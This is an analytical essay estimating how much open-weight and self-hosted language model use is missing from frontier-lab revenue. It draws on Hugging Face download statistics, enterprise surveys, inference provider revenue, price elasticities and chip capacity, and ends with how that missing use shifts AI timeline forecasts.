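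### What Hugging Face counts

Hugging Face can count a download even when no one has downloaded a model. According to its *Models Download Stats*, the site counts requests for certain files. By default the file is config.json, a short description of the model that a program reads before it loads the weights. A program that only checks whether this file has changed adds one to the count. For GGUF, a format popular for running models on ordinary computers, the site counts every file, so a person who copies a folder with ten versions of one model adds ten downloads.

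Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* says its download figures "are not deduplicated by user", so the same user can also be counted many times. In a thread on the company's forum, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users report that all-time counts fell from one day to the next, for reasons nobody outside the company could establish.

The most detailed analysis of these counts comes from Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*. They tracked about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT and left out image generators and other kinds of model. Cumulative downloads reached 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the 339 million of a year before. Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million and Meta's Llama models 476 million. (Elsewhere they give a total of more than 3 billion, probably from before they removed suspicious spikes.)

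Part of the sixfold growth may come from a change of method. Lambert and Brand filtered abnormal spikes out of the daily data up to July 2025, but added the later months unfiltered. The growth is too large for the change in filtering to explain most of it.

About three-quarters of the downloads went to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and a third went to models with 7 to 9 billion. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on most laptops. By May 2026 the most-downloaded model on their lists was a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads images as well as text, with 207 million downloads. DeepSeek-R1, the most-downloaded of the very large models, had 25 million.

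### Why downloads are not use

Small models lead in downloads partly because programmers use them in automated tests. Software companies test their code every time somebody changes it, often on a fresh machine that has to download everything again. A test only has to show that a model loads and produces text, so programmers choose the smallest model that works. For example, the tests for vLLM, a popular program for running language models, download OPT-125M, a tiny Meta model that hardly anyone uses for anything else.

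Large deployments have the opposite effect. If the firm with the customer support tickets summarises 5,000 of them a day at 450 tokens each, it processes 2.25 million tokens a day, or about 820 million a year, but it may have downloaded the model only once. Some deployments never appear in Hugging Face's counts because cloud companies keep their own copies of popular weights and many Chinese users download from ModelScope, a separate site.

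Lambert and Brand acknowledge these problems but argue that downloads follow the same trends as other evidence of use. That holds for countries, since Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads and in OpenRouter traffic at about the same time. The trends match much less well for individual developers. Qwen had 46% of the downloads they tracked, but DeepSeek led in routed tokens. Llama had dropped out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten of open models by August 2025, yet it was downloaded another 152 million times over the next six months. Those downloads could reflect a lot of self-hosted use that routers don't record, a lot of automated testing, or both.

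Downloads are more informative for large models, because few programmers would test their code on a model that needs several expensive chips. Lambert and Brand therefore compare each model only with others of similar size. Their Relative Adoption Metric divides a model's downloads a given number of days after release by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after 180 days, meaning it had about twenty times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model. MiniMax M2.1 fell from 4.2 after a week to 0.8 after three months. The metric shows which models are becoming popular, but not how many tokens they process.

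Download counts allow only a very rough estimate of self-hosted use. Qwen and the next eight developers had about 225 million downloads between them in February 2026. If one download in a hundred put a model on a machine that processed 100,000 tokens a day, those machines would process roughly 1.6 trillion tokens a week. If one download in ten did, and each machine processed a million tokens a day, the total would be roughly 157 trillion a week. Both pairs of assumptions are believable, and the download data don't show which is more accurate.

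### Removing the duplicates

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) cleaned up the download counts using Hugging Face's internal logs, which several of them could access because they worked there. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. That left 851,000 models, including image and speech models, from June 2020 to August 2025.

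Old models still had implausibly many downloads, because outdated software kept fetching them. For most results, the team therefore counted only downloads of models that were less than a year old at the time. By this measure, models from unaffiliated individuals received 33.8% of downloads in the year to August 2025, followed by online communities with no single home country (23.8%), Chinese developers (17.1%) and American developers (15.8%).

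DeepSeek also ranked ahead of Qwen, with 9.6% of downloads against 4.6%, reversing the order in *The ATOM Report*. Removing repeat downloads probably explains some of the difference, since Qwen's small models are the natural choice for tests. The one-year limit also matters, and so does the team's choice to credit the uploader when somebody else converted a Qwen model to another format and uploaded it again. Forecasters asking which developer's models people run can therefore get opposite answers from the same website's logs.

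Counting one download per user per day is still a poor measure of use. A test server that fetches a model every morning counts 365 times a year, while a bank that serves its whole staff from one copy may count once. Longpre and colleagues call downloads at best a proxy for real usage, better suited to showing broad trends than precise quantities. The logs also end in August 2025, before most of the growth in open-weight use on routers.

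### What surveys ask

Researchers could measure self-hosting directly by asking firms how much of their AI use runs on models they operate themselves, but they tend to ask only whether a firm uses or plans to use open-weight models, not who runs them. In a Capgemini survey, 58% of the 259 executives who answered a question about their choice of models expected to use more open-weight ones, according to EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026). A firm could do so without self-hosting by buying from an inference provider, whose revenue a forecaster can at least look for.

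VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) comes closer. The September 2026 survey had 102 qualified respondents who worked at or advised organisations with 100 or more employees. The 62 who planned to adopt a new computing platform within a year named the ones they were considering. Only 8% named a cluster of chips on their own premises or in rented data-centre space, and 5% named an open-source system they would manage themselves. Google Cloud and Oracle's cloud each had 31%.

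Those percentages represent about five and three people. They also concern future purchases, so a company that already has enough chips of its own would not appear. Another 18% were considering specialised AI clouds such as CoreWeave, where customers can rent chips and run any model on them. Running a model on rented chips also counts as self-hosting, but the survey doesn't separate it from other uses of those clouds. The answers suggest that few firms are about to build their own clusters, but provide little evidence of how many self-host now.

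Many firms may not know what share of their AI use is open-weight, so survey answers about it are likely to include many guesses. Among the enterprises that answered VentureBeat's question about which of their models were open-weight, 27% did not know or could not say with confidence. Most of the surveyed enterprises that ran open-weight models could not say whether any came from a Chinese laboratory.

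A survey that gives every firm equal weight is also a poor measure of token use, because a few heavy users account for much of the total. Blake cites a 281-fold gap in spending between the median enterprise AI user and the one at the 99th percentile. If only one firm in a hundred self-hosted but it used AI very heavily, self-hosting could still make up a large share of all use.

Interviews with executives suggest that self-hosted use was uncommon in mid-2026. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, described open-weight models in August as far from the norm in enterprises, though more popular in heavily regulated industries. PwC's chief AI engineer, Scott Likens, said open-weight models were one of the top three subjects clients raised, but that he did not see them used "at scale". A regulated organization, such as a bank or hospital, that chooses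 open weights to keep its data private has a strong reason to run the models itself.

### AT&T and other companies

The best-documented large user is the American telephone company AT&T. It processes about 45 billion tokens a day and runs about 40% of its AI workloads on open models, with a target of 70% within a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. The 40% is a share of tasks or applications, though people sometimes repeat it as a share of AT&T's AI use. Some workloads use far more tokens than others. If AT&T moved its simplest and most token-heavy jobs first, open models would process more than 40% of its tokens.

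The figure also does not show how much of this AT&T runs itself. Some of it is probably self-hosted. De Looper (2026) reports in *AT&T runs OTel 2.0 on AMD and Dell hardware* that AT&T adjusts open models with its own data and has put OTel 2.0, an open model for the telecommunications industry, into production on AMD chips in Dell servers. Other open-model workloads could be running at a cloud company or an inference provider.

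AT&T wants its staff to spend no more on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models over the next few years than they do now, and to rely more on open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*. If it succeeds, its employees' use of AI could grow severalfold without adding to frontier-lab revenue, and a forecaster who relies on that revenue would miss the growth.

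Other companies have given similar accounts, usually with less detail. Tinder's chief technology officer told reporters that in January the dating company expected to spend about $1 million on AI in 2026, but by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year. It now sends some of its users' requests to open-weight models. Morgan (2026), in *I'm the cofounder of the world’s largest platform to run open models*, describes a financial technology firm that used 60% of its annual budget in the first three months of a contract for a frontier model. Morgan runs Ollama, whose software lets people run open models on their own machines, so he has a commercial interest in such stories. Neither account makes clear who operates the open models.

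Digital Realty, a data-centre owner, is a clearer case of self-hosting. It built an internal chat system on open-weight models and switches between open and closed models depending on how sensitive the task is. Some company data goes only to models on its private infrastructure, and 机器之心 quotes a Digital Realty director as saying that customer data never goes to an outside frontier model. Because these restrictions are based on sensitivity, OpenAI and Anthropic could not have won that work by cutting their prices.

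If AT&T's open models handle 40% of its tokens, they process 18 billion a day, or 126 billion a week. OpenRouter handled 250 trillion in the last full week of November, so matching it would take about 2,000 companies with AT&T's volume of open-model use. If OpenRouter has 2% to 6% of the world's tokens, the world uses about 4,200 trillion to 12,500 trillion a week, and adding one percent to that total would take about 330 to 1,000 such companies. Few companies are as large as AT&T, so self-hosting by ordinary businesses probably adds no more than a few percent to the world's tokens.

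Technology companies could add much more. ByteDance's Doubao models handle 180 trillion tokens a day, 4,000 times as many as AT&T uses in total. The Doubao models are mainly closed, but a company with as many users could run open-weight models in its apps just as easily. Meta and Alibaba both develop open-weight models and own apps with very large audiences. When a developer runs its own open model in its own product, it has no reason to download the weights from Hugging Face, no outside customer pays by the token, and a survey of ordinary enterprises will not cover it.

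Meta's recent releases make its position harder to judge. In October it launched a closed model, Muse Wonder, and three days later it published the weights of a different model, Muse Spark Open. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, observes that Meta makes no money directly from either. If Meta uses the closed model in its apps, that use is missing from frontier-lab revenue but isn't open-weight use. Internal use at a handful of companies like these is probably the largest gap in the evidence on self-hosting. Some of Alibaba's internal use may already be in the Chinese national totals, so a forecaster who added it separately might count it twice.

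### From chips to tokens

Hardware sets a ceiling on self-hosted use, because a company can't process more tokens than its chips allow. The calculation is short:

tokens per day = number of chips × tokens per second per chip × 86,400 × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of its chips' capacity that a company uses. Suppose a company has 100 chips that can each process 1,000 tokens a second, and its utilisation is 25%. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so it processes 100 × 1,000 × 86,400 × 0.25, or about 2.2 billion tokens a day.

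Utilisation of 25% is a reasonable guess for many firms. In VentureBeat's survey, 81% of the enterprises running AI in production said that the GPUs they use, the chips that do most AI work, sit idle at least half the time. The figure in August was 80%. Utilisation at those firms is at most 50%, and a busy chip may still run well below its full speed. The ticket-summarising firm would be an extreme case. A chip that processes 1,000 tokens a second would finish the firm's 2.25 million daily tokens in under 40 minutes and sit idle for the rest of the day.

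The number of tokens per second is harder to estimate because it depends on the chip, the size of the model and how many requests arrive together. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each new token, but one reading can serve dozens of requests at once. An inference provider with thousands of customers can therefore get far more tokens from the same chip than a firm with a few users. Input is also much faster to process than output, because the chip can process many input tokens together but has to generate each request's output one token at a time.

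The table uses three assumed speeds, all at 25% utilisation. The last two columns show how many chips it would take to handle AT&T's open-model use, if that is 18 billion tokens a day, and to match OpenRouter's late November traffic of about 36 trillion a day.

| Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per chip per day | Chips to handle AT&T's open-model use | Chips to match OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
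| 500 | 11 million | 1,670 | 3.3 million |
| 1,000 | 22 million | 830 | 1.7 million |
| 5,000 | 108 million | 170 | 330,000 |

AT&T could therefore run all its open models on about 200 to 2,000 chips, which a company its size can easily afford. Matching OpenRouter would take at least hundreds of thousands of chips, spread across many companies.

To turn this into an upper limit on all self-hosted use, a forecaster would need to know how many chips firms outside the AI laboratories own or rent, and how many of those chips run open-weight language models. Sales figures can help with only the first number. If most chips are idle half the time, a forecaster who counted chips and assumed that they ran at full speed would also overestimate these firms' use at least twofold.

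### Laptops and phones

The same reasoning gives an upper limit for a laptop. A model with 8 billion parameters stored at four bits each takes up 4 gigabytes, and the laptop has to read all of it to generate each token. If its memory can deliver 100 gigabytes a second, the laptop can generate at most 25 tokens a second for a single user. At that rate, half an hour of generation a day produces 45,000 tokens.

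It would take almost 800 million such laptops to match OpenRouter's daily token count. But nearly all of those tokens are input, much of it text that agents send repeatedly, so the comparison understates the laptops' share of generated text. If 2% of OpenRouter's tokens are output, which is consistent with the 1% it found for agents, about 16 million laptops would generate as much text as all the models on the platform. On-device use could therefore be a trivial share of tokens and still produce a lot of text.

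Some open models now suit personal machines better than their size suggests. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, so by the same calculation a laptop with enough memory to hold it could generate more than 60 tokens a second. Lambert and Brand call it the clearest breakout among the Qwen3.5 models, with more than ten times the downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class after a week. Meta's much larger Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, runs on two Mac Studios, Apple's high-end desktop computers, according to Patience.

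The best evidence that people self-host models comes from which copies they download. LM Studio is a desktop application for running models, and MLX is software for running them on Apple's computers. Communities around each convert other developers' models into formats that work with it. In the year to August 2025, copies from these two communities made up 19% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues counted for models less than a year old. LM Studio's community alone had 16.4%, more than any developer of original models. Hobbyists often try a model briefly and delete it, so their share of use is probably smaller than their share of downloads.

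There is even less evidence about use on phones. Two of the ten most-downloaded recent models in the same data were small Llama and Qwen models in the MLC format, which programmers use to run models on phones and in web browsers. Together they had about 1.9% of downloads, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-V3. A website that runs a model in the visitor's browser has to send the weights to each new visitor, so these downloads may correspond to individual people more closely than most. But a phone app can include its model or fetch it from the app maker's servers, and Hugging Face would then record no downloads, however many people used the app.

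## What the unrecorded use is worth in money

If open-weight models produce between a fifth and two-fifths of the world's tokens, frontier-lab revenue leaves out a lot of use. But it may leave out little value, because some of those tokens cost almost nothing. The inference provider Baseten charges a penny per million tokens for joey-1, an open model of its own, according to *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round* (Dina, 2026). At that price, processing a trillion tokens would cost $10,000.

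### What inference providers earn

Three American companies, Fireworks, Together AI and Baseten, have grown large mainly by running open models for other businesses. Fireworks' *Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR*, from July 2026, gives an annual revenue run rate of more than $1 billion and traffic of more than 40 trillion tokens a day, which works out to about 7 cents per million tokens. The true price per token is probably lower, because Fireworks also sells reserved computing capacity. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026), by late October Fireworks was seeking a valuation of up to $40 billion, about 40 times its July run rate, and had not published a newer revenue figure.

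Together AI reported that its annual bookings passed $1.15 billion in the second quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Together AI Raises $800 Million to Scale Cheaper Open-Source Models*. Bookings are the value of signed contracts and can be well above revenue. Sacra's *Together AI* gives an outside estimate of $1 billion in annualised revenue in February 2026, up from about $618 million two months earlier. Some of this does not come from selling tokens, because the company also rents out clusters of up to thousands of chips for training models, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Together AI raises $800M to grow its AI-optimized public cloud*.

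*Baseten Raises $3 Billion at $30 Billion Valuation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Baseten announced in December that its annual recurring revenue had tripled since its previous fundraising in June, but the article gives no dollar total. The nearest base is Sacra's estimate of $600 million in March. Tripling that gives $1.8 billion, or more if revenue grew between March and June.

| Provider | Run rate | Date | Basis |
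|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | Over $1 billion | July 2026 | Company statement |
| Together AI | About $1 billion | February 2026 | Outside estimate |
| Baseten | About $1.8 billion | December 2026 | Outside estimate for March, tripled |
| Total | About $3.8 billion | | |

The three providers together earn about 3% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have a combined run rate of about $131 billion. The figures for Fireworks and Together AI are old for such a fast-growing industry, but if both companies have doubled their revenue since, the three providers' total is still under $6 billion, or between 4% and 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's.

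Revenue per token has moved in opposite directions at different providers. In a press release, Fireworks (2026) reported that its revenue had grown fivefold while its daily tokens had nearly tripled, so it earned considerably more per token. Baseten's *Announcing our Series F* reports that revenue grew twentyfold and inference volume fortyfold over a year, so its revenue per unit of inference halved. A forecast based only on Baseten's revenue would have missed half the growth in its customers' use.

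### Adding developers and clouds without double counting

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba also sell output from their own open models. Epoch AI estimated that China's six leading AI firms earned a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. If that ratio still holds, the six firms take in about $13 billion a year. Open-weight API sales must be well below that, since the estimate covers all AI revenue.

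Adding the whole Chinese total of $13 billion to the American providers' $6 billion gives $19 billion. Open-weight models therefore probably bring in between $4 billion and $19 billion a year for the companies that sell their output, or 3% to 15% of frontier-lab revenue. The range is wide mainly because much of the Chinese total could come from closed models and apps. It also omits smaller providers and the big cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell both open and closed models, and usually report cloud revenue without separating the two.

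Most of OpenRouter's sales do not belong in the total. When a customer buys DeepSeek output from Fireworks through OpenRouter, the money that reaches Fireworks is already counted in its revenue. Only OpenRouter's fee adds to the total, and *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) puts that fee at 5.5% for customers who buy credits. Hardware sales also have to be left out, because inference providers pay for their chips out of what customers pay them.

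### Products built on open weights

Much of the money customers spend on open-weight AI goes to the makers of finished products. Fireworks names Cursor's coding models and Harvey's legal AI among the products that run on its service. Together AI's customers include Cursor and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin.

These companies' revenue overlaps with the providers', so it is better to keep product revenue separate and ask how much of it reaches each kind of model supplier. According to Verdict, Baseten claims that 30% to 50% of leading application companies' model spending goes to customised and post-trained models (post-training adapts a finished model to particular work). Baseten sells post-training, so its choice of "leading" companies may inflate the share.

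Suppose a coding tool collects $100 from a customer and spends $60 on models, the proportion given earlier for Cursor. If it spends 40% of the $60 on customised open models, $24 goes to an inference provider and $36 to OpenAI or Anthropic. The customer still pays $100 and may notice no difference. The $24 could cover far more than 40% of the tool's tokens, because tokens from open models are much cheaper.

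### The tenfold price gap

OpenRouter's data for late November 2026 show how large the price difference has become. Open-weight models had 78% of the tokens and about 26% of the spending, which leaves 22% of the tokens and 74% of the spending for closed models. The average price of an open-weight token relative to a closed one was therefore:

(26 ÷ 78) ÷ (74 ÷ 22) = 0.33 ÷ 3.36 ≈ 0.10

The same data give a rough price in dollars. OpenRouter's average price was between 82 cents and $1.00 per million tokens in early January, and an 84% fall left it at perhaps 14 cents. At that price, the 250 trillion tokens it handled in the last full week of November cost about $35 million. Open-weight models would have received about $9 million for 195 trillion tokens, or 4.7 cents per million, and closed models about $26 million for 55 trillion tokens, or 47 cents per million. Fireworks' price of 7 cents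 per million, from a different set of customers, suggests that OpenRouter's open-weight price is not unusual.

If every open-weight token had cost as much as the average closed one, customers would have paid about $92 million for them, or about 3.5 times (78 ÷ 22) what they spent on closed models. A forecaster who valued all tokens at the closed price would conclude that closed-model spending accounted for less than a quarter of the value of AI use on OpenRouter.

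This figure is an upper bound. If the price rose from 4.7 to 47 cents per million tokens, a developer who lets an agent reread its files a hundred times would shorten the files or give up the project. The average price of closed models also includes the most expensive models doing the hardest work, whereas a customer who lost access to DeepSeek might switch to a small, cheap closed model. Models also split text into tokens differently and write different amounts before answering, so one may need twice as many tokens as another for the same job.

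### One day of DeepSeek's traffic, priced four ways

An old but unusually complete disclosure from DeepSeek shows how much the choice of price matters. In March 2025 the company published the load on its V3 and R1 models over 24 hours at the end of February. The models processed 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. They ran on an average of about 1,814 Nvidia H800 chips. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, the hardware cost $87,072 for the day.

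DeepSeek also calculated that it would have earned $562,027 if it had charged R1's list price for every token. The table adds what the same tokens would have cost at OpenAI's list prices at the time for two closed reasoning models, o3-mini and o1.

| Price applied to the day's tokens | Total |
|---|---|
| Rented hardware | $87,072 |
| DeepSeek's list price for R1 | $562,027 |
| OpenAI's list price for o3-mini | About $1.2 million |
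| OpenAI's list price for o1 | About $16.6 million |

DeepSeek acknowledged that it received much less than $562,027 because it charged less for V3 than for R1, gave discounts at night, and let people use its website and app for free. Each of these lowered revenue without lowering use. DeepSeek did not publish its actual revenue, so the gap between revenue and list-price value is unknown.

The two OpenAI totals differ by a factor of almost 14. R1 scored about as well as o1 on several reasoning tests, so o1's price is a defensible comparison, but many of R1's users would have found o3-mini good enough. Some of the traffic also went to V3, which was not a reasoning model. The estimate therefore depends on which closed model is used for comparison, even for one developer on one day.

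### When self-hosting costs more than buying

DeepSeek's hardware cost about 11 cents per million tokens, more than twice what OpenRouter's customers paid for open-weight output in late 2026. Chips and software have improved since DeepSeek's figure, and the mix of tokens has changed. More than a fifth of DeepSeek's tokens were output, which takes the most computing, while agents' tokens on OpenRouter are almost all input, much of it cached.

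Self-hosting is usually less efficient than DeepSeek's own service. Each of DeepSeek's chips handled about 5,000 tokens a second around the clock, counting cached input. A company whose chips ran at that speed but sat idle three-quarters of the time would pay about 44 cents per million tokens at the same rent per chip, nearly the average price of closed models' tokens on OpenRouter.

If AT&T's open-model use is 18 billion tokens a day, its estimated value depends heavily on which of the three methods is used. Buying those tokens on OpenRouter would cost about $310,000 a year at the average open-weight price, or $3.1 million at the average closed price. At the speeds considered earlier, processing them would take 170 to 1,670 rented chips, which would cost between $3 million and $29 million a year. AT&T's work probably involves less cached text than an agent's, so it would pay more than OpenRouter's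 average for either kind of model, and the gap between hosting and buying is likely smaller than these estimates show.

A hardware bill can still be good evidence of value. A hospital that spends $3 million on chips because it cannot send patient records to an outside company must think the work is worth at least that much. But if most of the chips sit idle, the $3 million is a poor measure of how much AI the hospital used.

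### How buyers respond to price

To narrow the range between what customers paid and 3.5 times closed spending, a forecaster needs to know how many open-weight tokens people would still buy at the closed price. Economists describe this with price elasticity, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. If elasticity is zero, customers buy the same amount at any price, and if it is one, purchases fall in proportion to the price increase, so total spending stays the same.

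Demirer and colleagues estimated price elasticities from OpenRouter data collected up to late 2025. Several providers often sell the same open model and change their prices on different days, so the team could hold the model constant and compare how many tokens each provider sold as its price changed. They found elasticities just above one. They call these estimates preliminary because providers may change prices in response to demand, and the method cannot fully correct for this.

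Demand for one provider's version of a model should be more price-elastic than demand for open models as a whole. If Fireworks raises its price for a DeepSeek model, a customer can buy the same model from Together AI within minutes. If every provider raised its price tenfold, the customer would have to switch to another kind of model, use less AI or pay the higher price. The short-run elasticity for all open-weight use is therefore probably below one.

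The table applies three constant elasticities to a tenfold price rise on OpenRouter. Spending changes by a factor of 10^(1 − e), where e is the elasticity. The last column values each token at the most its buyer would have paid, capped at the closed price. A customer who paid 5 cents for a million tokens but would have paid 30 cents counts for 30 cents in that column, even though that customer would buy nothing at 47 cents.

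| Elasticity | Tokens still bought at the closed price | Spending on them, as a multiple of closed spending | Value to buyers, as a multiple of closed spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.35 | 1.2 |

For an elasticity between 0.5 and 1, customers' spending on these tokens would be between about a third and slightly over 100% of what they now spend on closed models. The lower figure is what they already pay. The value they receive is higher, between 1.2 and 1.9 times closed spending, because many of them would have been willing to pay more than they do. A forecaster needs the spending figure to estimate the sales that closed developers are missing and the value figure to estimate how useful AI has become.

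These elasticities describe quick responses. Over a year or more, developers can redesign their products around the price of tokens, so the long-run elasticity is probably higher. OpenRouter's paid tokens grew 52-fold from January to November, as prices fell and models became much better at working as agents. Attributing all of that growth to falling prices would give an elasticity of about 2.2, which is surely far too high. At that elasticity, a return to closed prices would eliminate nearly all of the open-weight use.

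### How much buyers pay for the newest models

Quality also matters to the comparison, because the strongest open models lag the best closed ones by some months. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks weekly sales of 358 model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. Each version is a fixed set of weights, so any loss of revenue share comes from changes around it, not from wear. The typical frontier version lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from rival developers took about four-fifths of the lost share.

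A model version can lose market share without losing sales. The market grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, and the median version still on sale after a year earned about as much as it had at the start. The study covers only people who can switch models by editing one line of code, whom Zhang and colleagues describe as unusually sensitive to price and capability.

According to the study, developers seldom cut the list price of a model already on sale, but new models do the same work for less, and the price of a given level of quality falls by about 70% a year. At that rate, the price halves in about seven months, which is the lag the AI Futures Project estimates for Chinese models. If an open model should be compared with a closed model of the same ability, its tokens should count at perhaps half the average closed price. The upper bound on OpenRouter then falls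 from 3.5 times closed spending to about 1.8 times, and an elasticity of 0.5 gives 0.8 times. This adjustment is crude, because many closed tokens also come from older or smaller models.

How much buyers pay for a newer model depends on the task. In programming, a frontier version lost half its share of tokens in nine weeks. In role-play it took seven months, and in translation the share did not decline. Demirer and colleagues had found a similar split: people used models close to the frontier for programming and much less capable ones for role-play and translation. Someone translating product descriptions gains little from a better model, so paying ten times as much for one would make no sense, even though the translation is useful.

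### Low-value work or cheap valuable work

People who trust revenue can point out that OpenRouter's customers still spend three-quarters of their money on closed models, which cost ten times as much, presumably for work where mistakes have serious consequences. Demirer and colleagues also found that when Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, most of its customers came from older Sonnet models, and demand for other developers' models changed little. These buyers apparently wanted something that a cheaper model with similar test scores did not offer. On this view, a low price mostly reflects simple tasks and repeated text, and the share of spending is a fair measure of how much the missing use matters.

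The opposing view is that competition, rather than usefulness, sets the price of open-weight output. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones with the same measured intelligence, so lower test scores cannot explain the tenfold gap. When many companies can download the same weights, none can charge much more than the cost of running them, however valuable the output is.

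The firm that summarises 5,000 support tickets a day can pay far less for AI than the summaries are worth. It processes about 820 million tokens a year, which would cost about $39 at OpenRouter's average price for open-weight models and $385 at its average for closed ones. An employee who took 30 seconds to read and summarise each ticket would need almost 42 hours for a single day's tickets. The summaries save the same labour whichever model writes them, but the firm would add about ten times as much to AI revenue by using a closed model.

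A low price alone does not prove that revenue understates the value of open models more than that of closed ones. In that example, even $385 is a tiny fraction of the wages for the work, so frontier-lab revenue leaves out most of the value of closed models too. The missing share of value is larger than the missing share of spending only if users of open models get more benefit per dollar than users of closed models do. Competition makes that likely, and the 90% price gap at equal test scores supports it, but the advantage is probably well below tenfold because buyers keep their most demanding work on closed models.

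### From OpenRouter to the whole market

The world appears to use between 4,200 trillion and 12,500 trillion tokens a week, and open-weight models produce perhaps a fifth to two-fifths of them. At OpenRouter's open-weight price of 4.7 cents per million tokens, the open-weight share would be worth between about $2 billion and $12 billion a year. This range overlaps with the $4 billion to $19 billion estimated from companies' revenue, although the two estimates share hardly any data. Both are much smaller than the $131 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic take in.

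At the average closed price, the same tokens would be worth about $20 billion to $122 billion. The upper figure is slightly below the two laboratories' combined run rate. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers would pay about $6 billion to $39 billion at that price, or about 5% to 30% of frontier-lab revenue. Large parts of the total come from Chinese apps that charge users little or nothing, and nobody has measured how those users would respond to any price. If most of them would leave rather than pay, the lower half of the $6 billion to $39 billion range is more believable.

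## How the missing use changes a timeline estimate

If a forecaster adds missing use to frontier-lab revenue, the larger total reaches any threshold sooner. How much sooner depends on the missing share and how fast revenue is growing. The estimated date can move by about five days to more than a year, but for some forecasts it should not move.

### From a missing share to a date

Let R be frontier-lab revenue and m the missing share. Revenue then covers the fraction 1 − m of all use, so total use is:

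T = R / (1 − m)

Suppose that revenue grows by a factor g each year, and that the forecaster expects transformative AI when total use reaches a threshold X. Total use reaches X when revenue reaches (1 − m)X. A forecaster who ignores the missing use waits until revenue itself reaches X. By then revenue has grown by a further factor of 1/(1 − m), which takes:

years too late = ln(1/(1 − m)) / ln(g)

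In late November 2026, open-weight models had about 26% of spending and 78% of tokens on OpenRouter. If revenue triples each year, the two shares give:

ln(1/0.74) / ln(3) = 0.301 / 1.099 = 0.27 years, or about 3 months

ln(1/0.22) / ln(3) = 1.514 / 1.099 = 1.38 years, or more than 16 months

These numbers only illustrate the method, because OpenRouter's customers use open-weight models far more than most people do. The table adds the rough estimates for the whole market. Its first two rows compare open-weight use with OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run rate of about $131 billion.

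| Measure of missing use | Missing share | Date moves earlier, threefold growth | Date moves earlier, tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of open-weight output, whole market | 3–13% | 0.3–1.5 months | 0.2–0.7 months |
| What open-weight users might pay at closed prices, whole market | 4–23% | 0.5–2.8 months | 0.2–1.4 months |
| Spending on OpenRouter | 26% | 3.3 months | 1.6 months |
| Open-weight tokens, whole market | 19–42% | 2.3–5.9 months | 1.1–2.8 months |
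| Tokens on OpenRouter | 78% | 16.5 months | 7.9 months |

The token rows are upper limits. They divide revenue by one minus the token share, which values every missing token at the average price of a closed-model token, and many buyers would not pay that much. The table also leaves out China's closed models, which also earn OpenAI and Anthropic nothing. Counting their tokens as missing would raise the whole-market token share to about 70% and the shift at threefold growth to about 13 months.

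Larsen's range for the arrival of AGI is two years wide and assumes tenfold growth. At that rate, the 16-month shift falls to about 8 months, or a third of the range, and the 26% spending share moves the date by about 7% of the range. These proportions hold at any growth rate, because slower growth lengthens the range and the shift by the same factor. Even the most extreme measure of missing use therefore matters less than Larsen's uncertainty about how much a company with AGI would earn.

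The formula should use the growth factor that applies shortly before the threshold, which matters for long forecasts. If revenue were growing by only 30% a year by then, a 26% missing share would move the date by almost 14 months instead of three.

### A constant share and a rising one

A constant missing share has no effect on growth rates. If revenue always covers three-quarters of spending, revenue and total spending both triple in the same year. When the share changes, the two growth factors differ:

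growth in T = growth in R × (1 − m at the start) / (1 − m at the end)

On OpenRouter, closed models' token use grew fifteenfold in the year to late November 2026, while the open-weight share of tokens rose from 31% to 78%. With these figures, the formula gives 15 × 0.69 / 0.22, or about 47-fold growth in all tokens, close to the growth of about 46-fold in the platform's own totals. Someone who tracked only closed models would have seen 15-fold growth, about a third of the actual factor.

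Open models accounted for about 4% of spending on OpenRouter in the summer of 2025. If their share had risen from 4% to 26% in one year, threefold growth in closed developers' revenue would mean total spending grew about 3.9-fold (3 × 0.96 / 0.74). The rise actually took about 16 months, which lowers the estimate to roughly 3.6-fold in a year.

Over several years, a rising share of missing spending affects a timeline estimate more than a large but constant one. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when total spending on AI will reach $10 trillion a year, starting from frontier-lab revenue of $131 billion that triples annually. If no spending is missing, this takes almost four years. If a constant 26% is missing, it takes about three years and eight months. If the missing share instead rises from 26%, so that total spending grows 3.9-fold each year, it takes just under three years.

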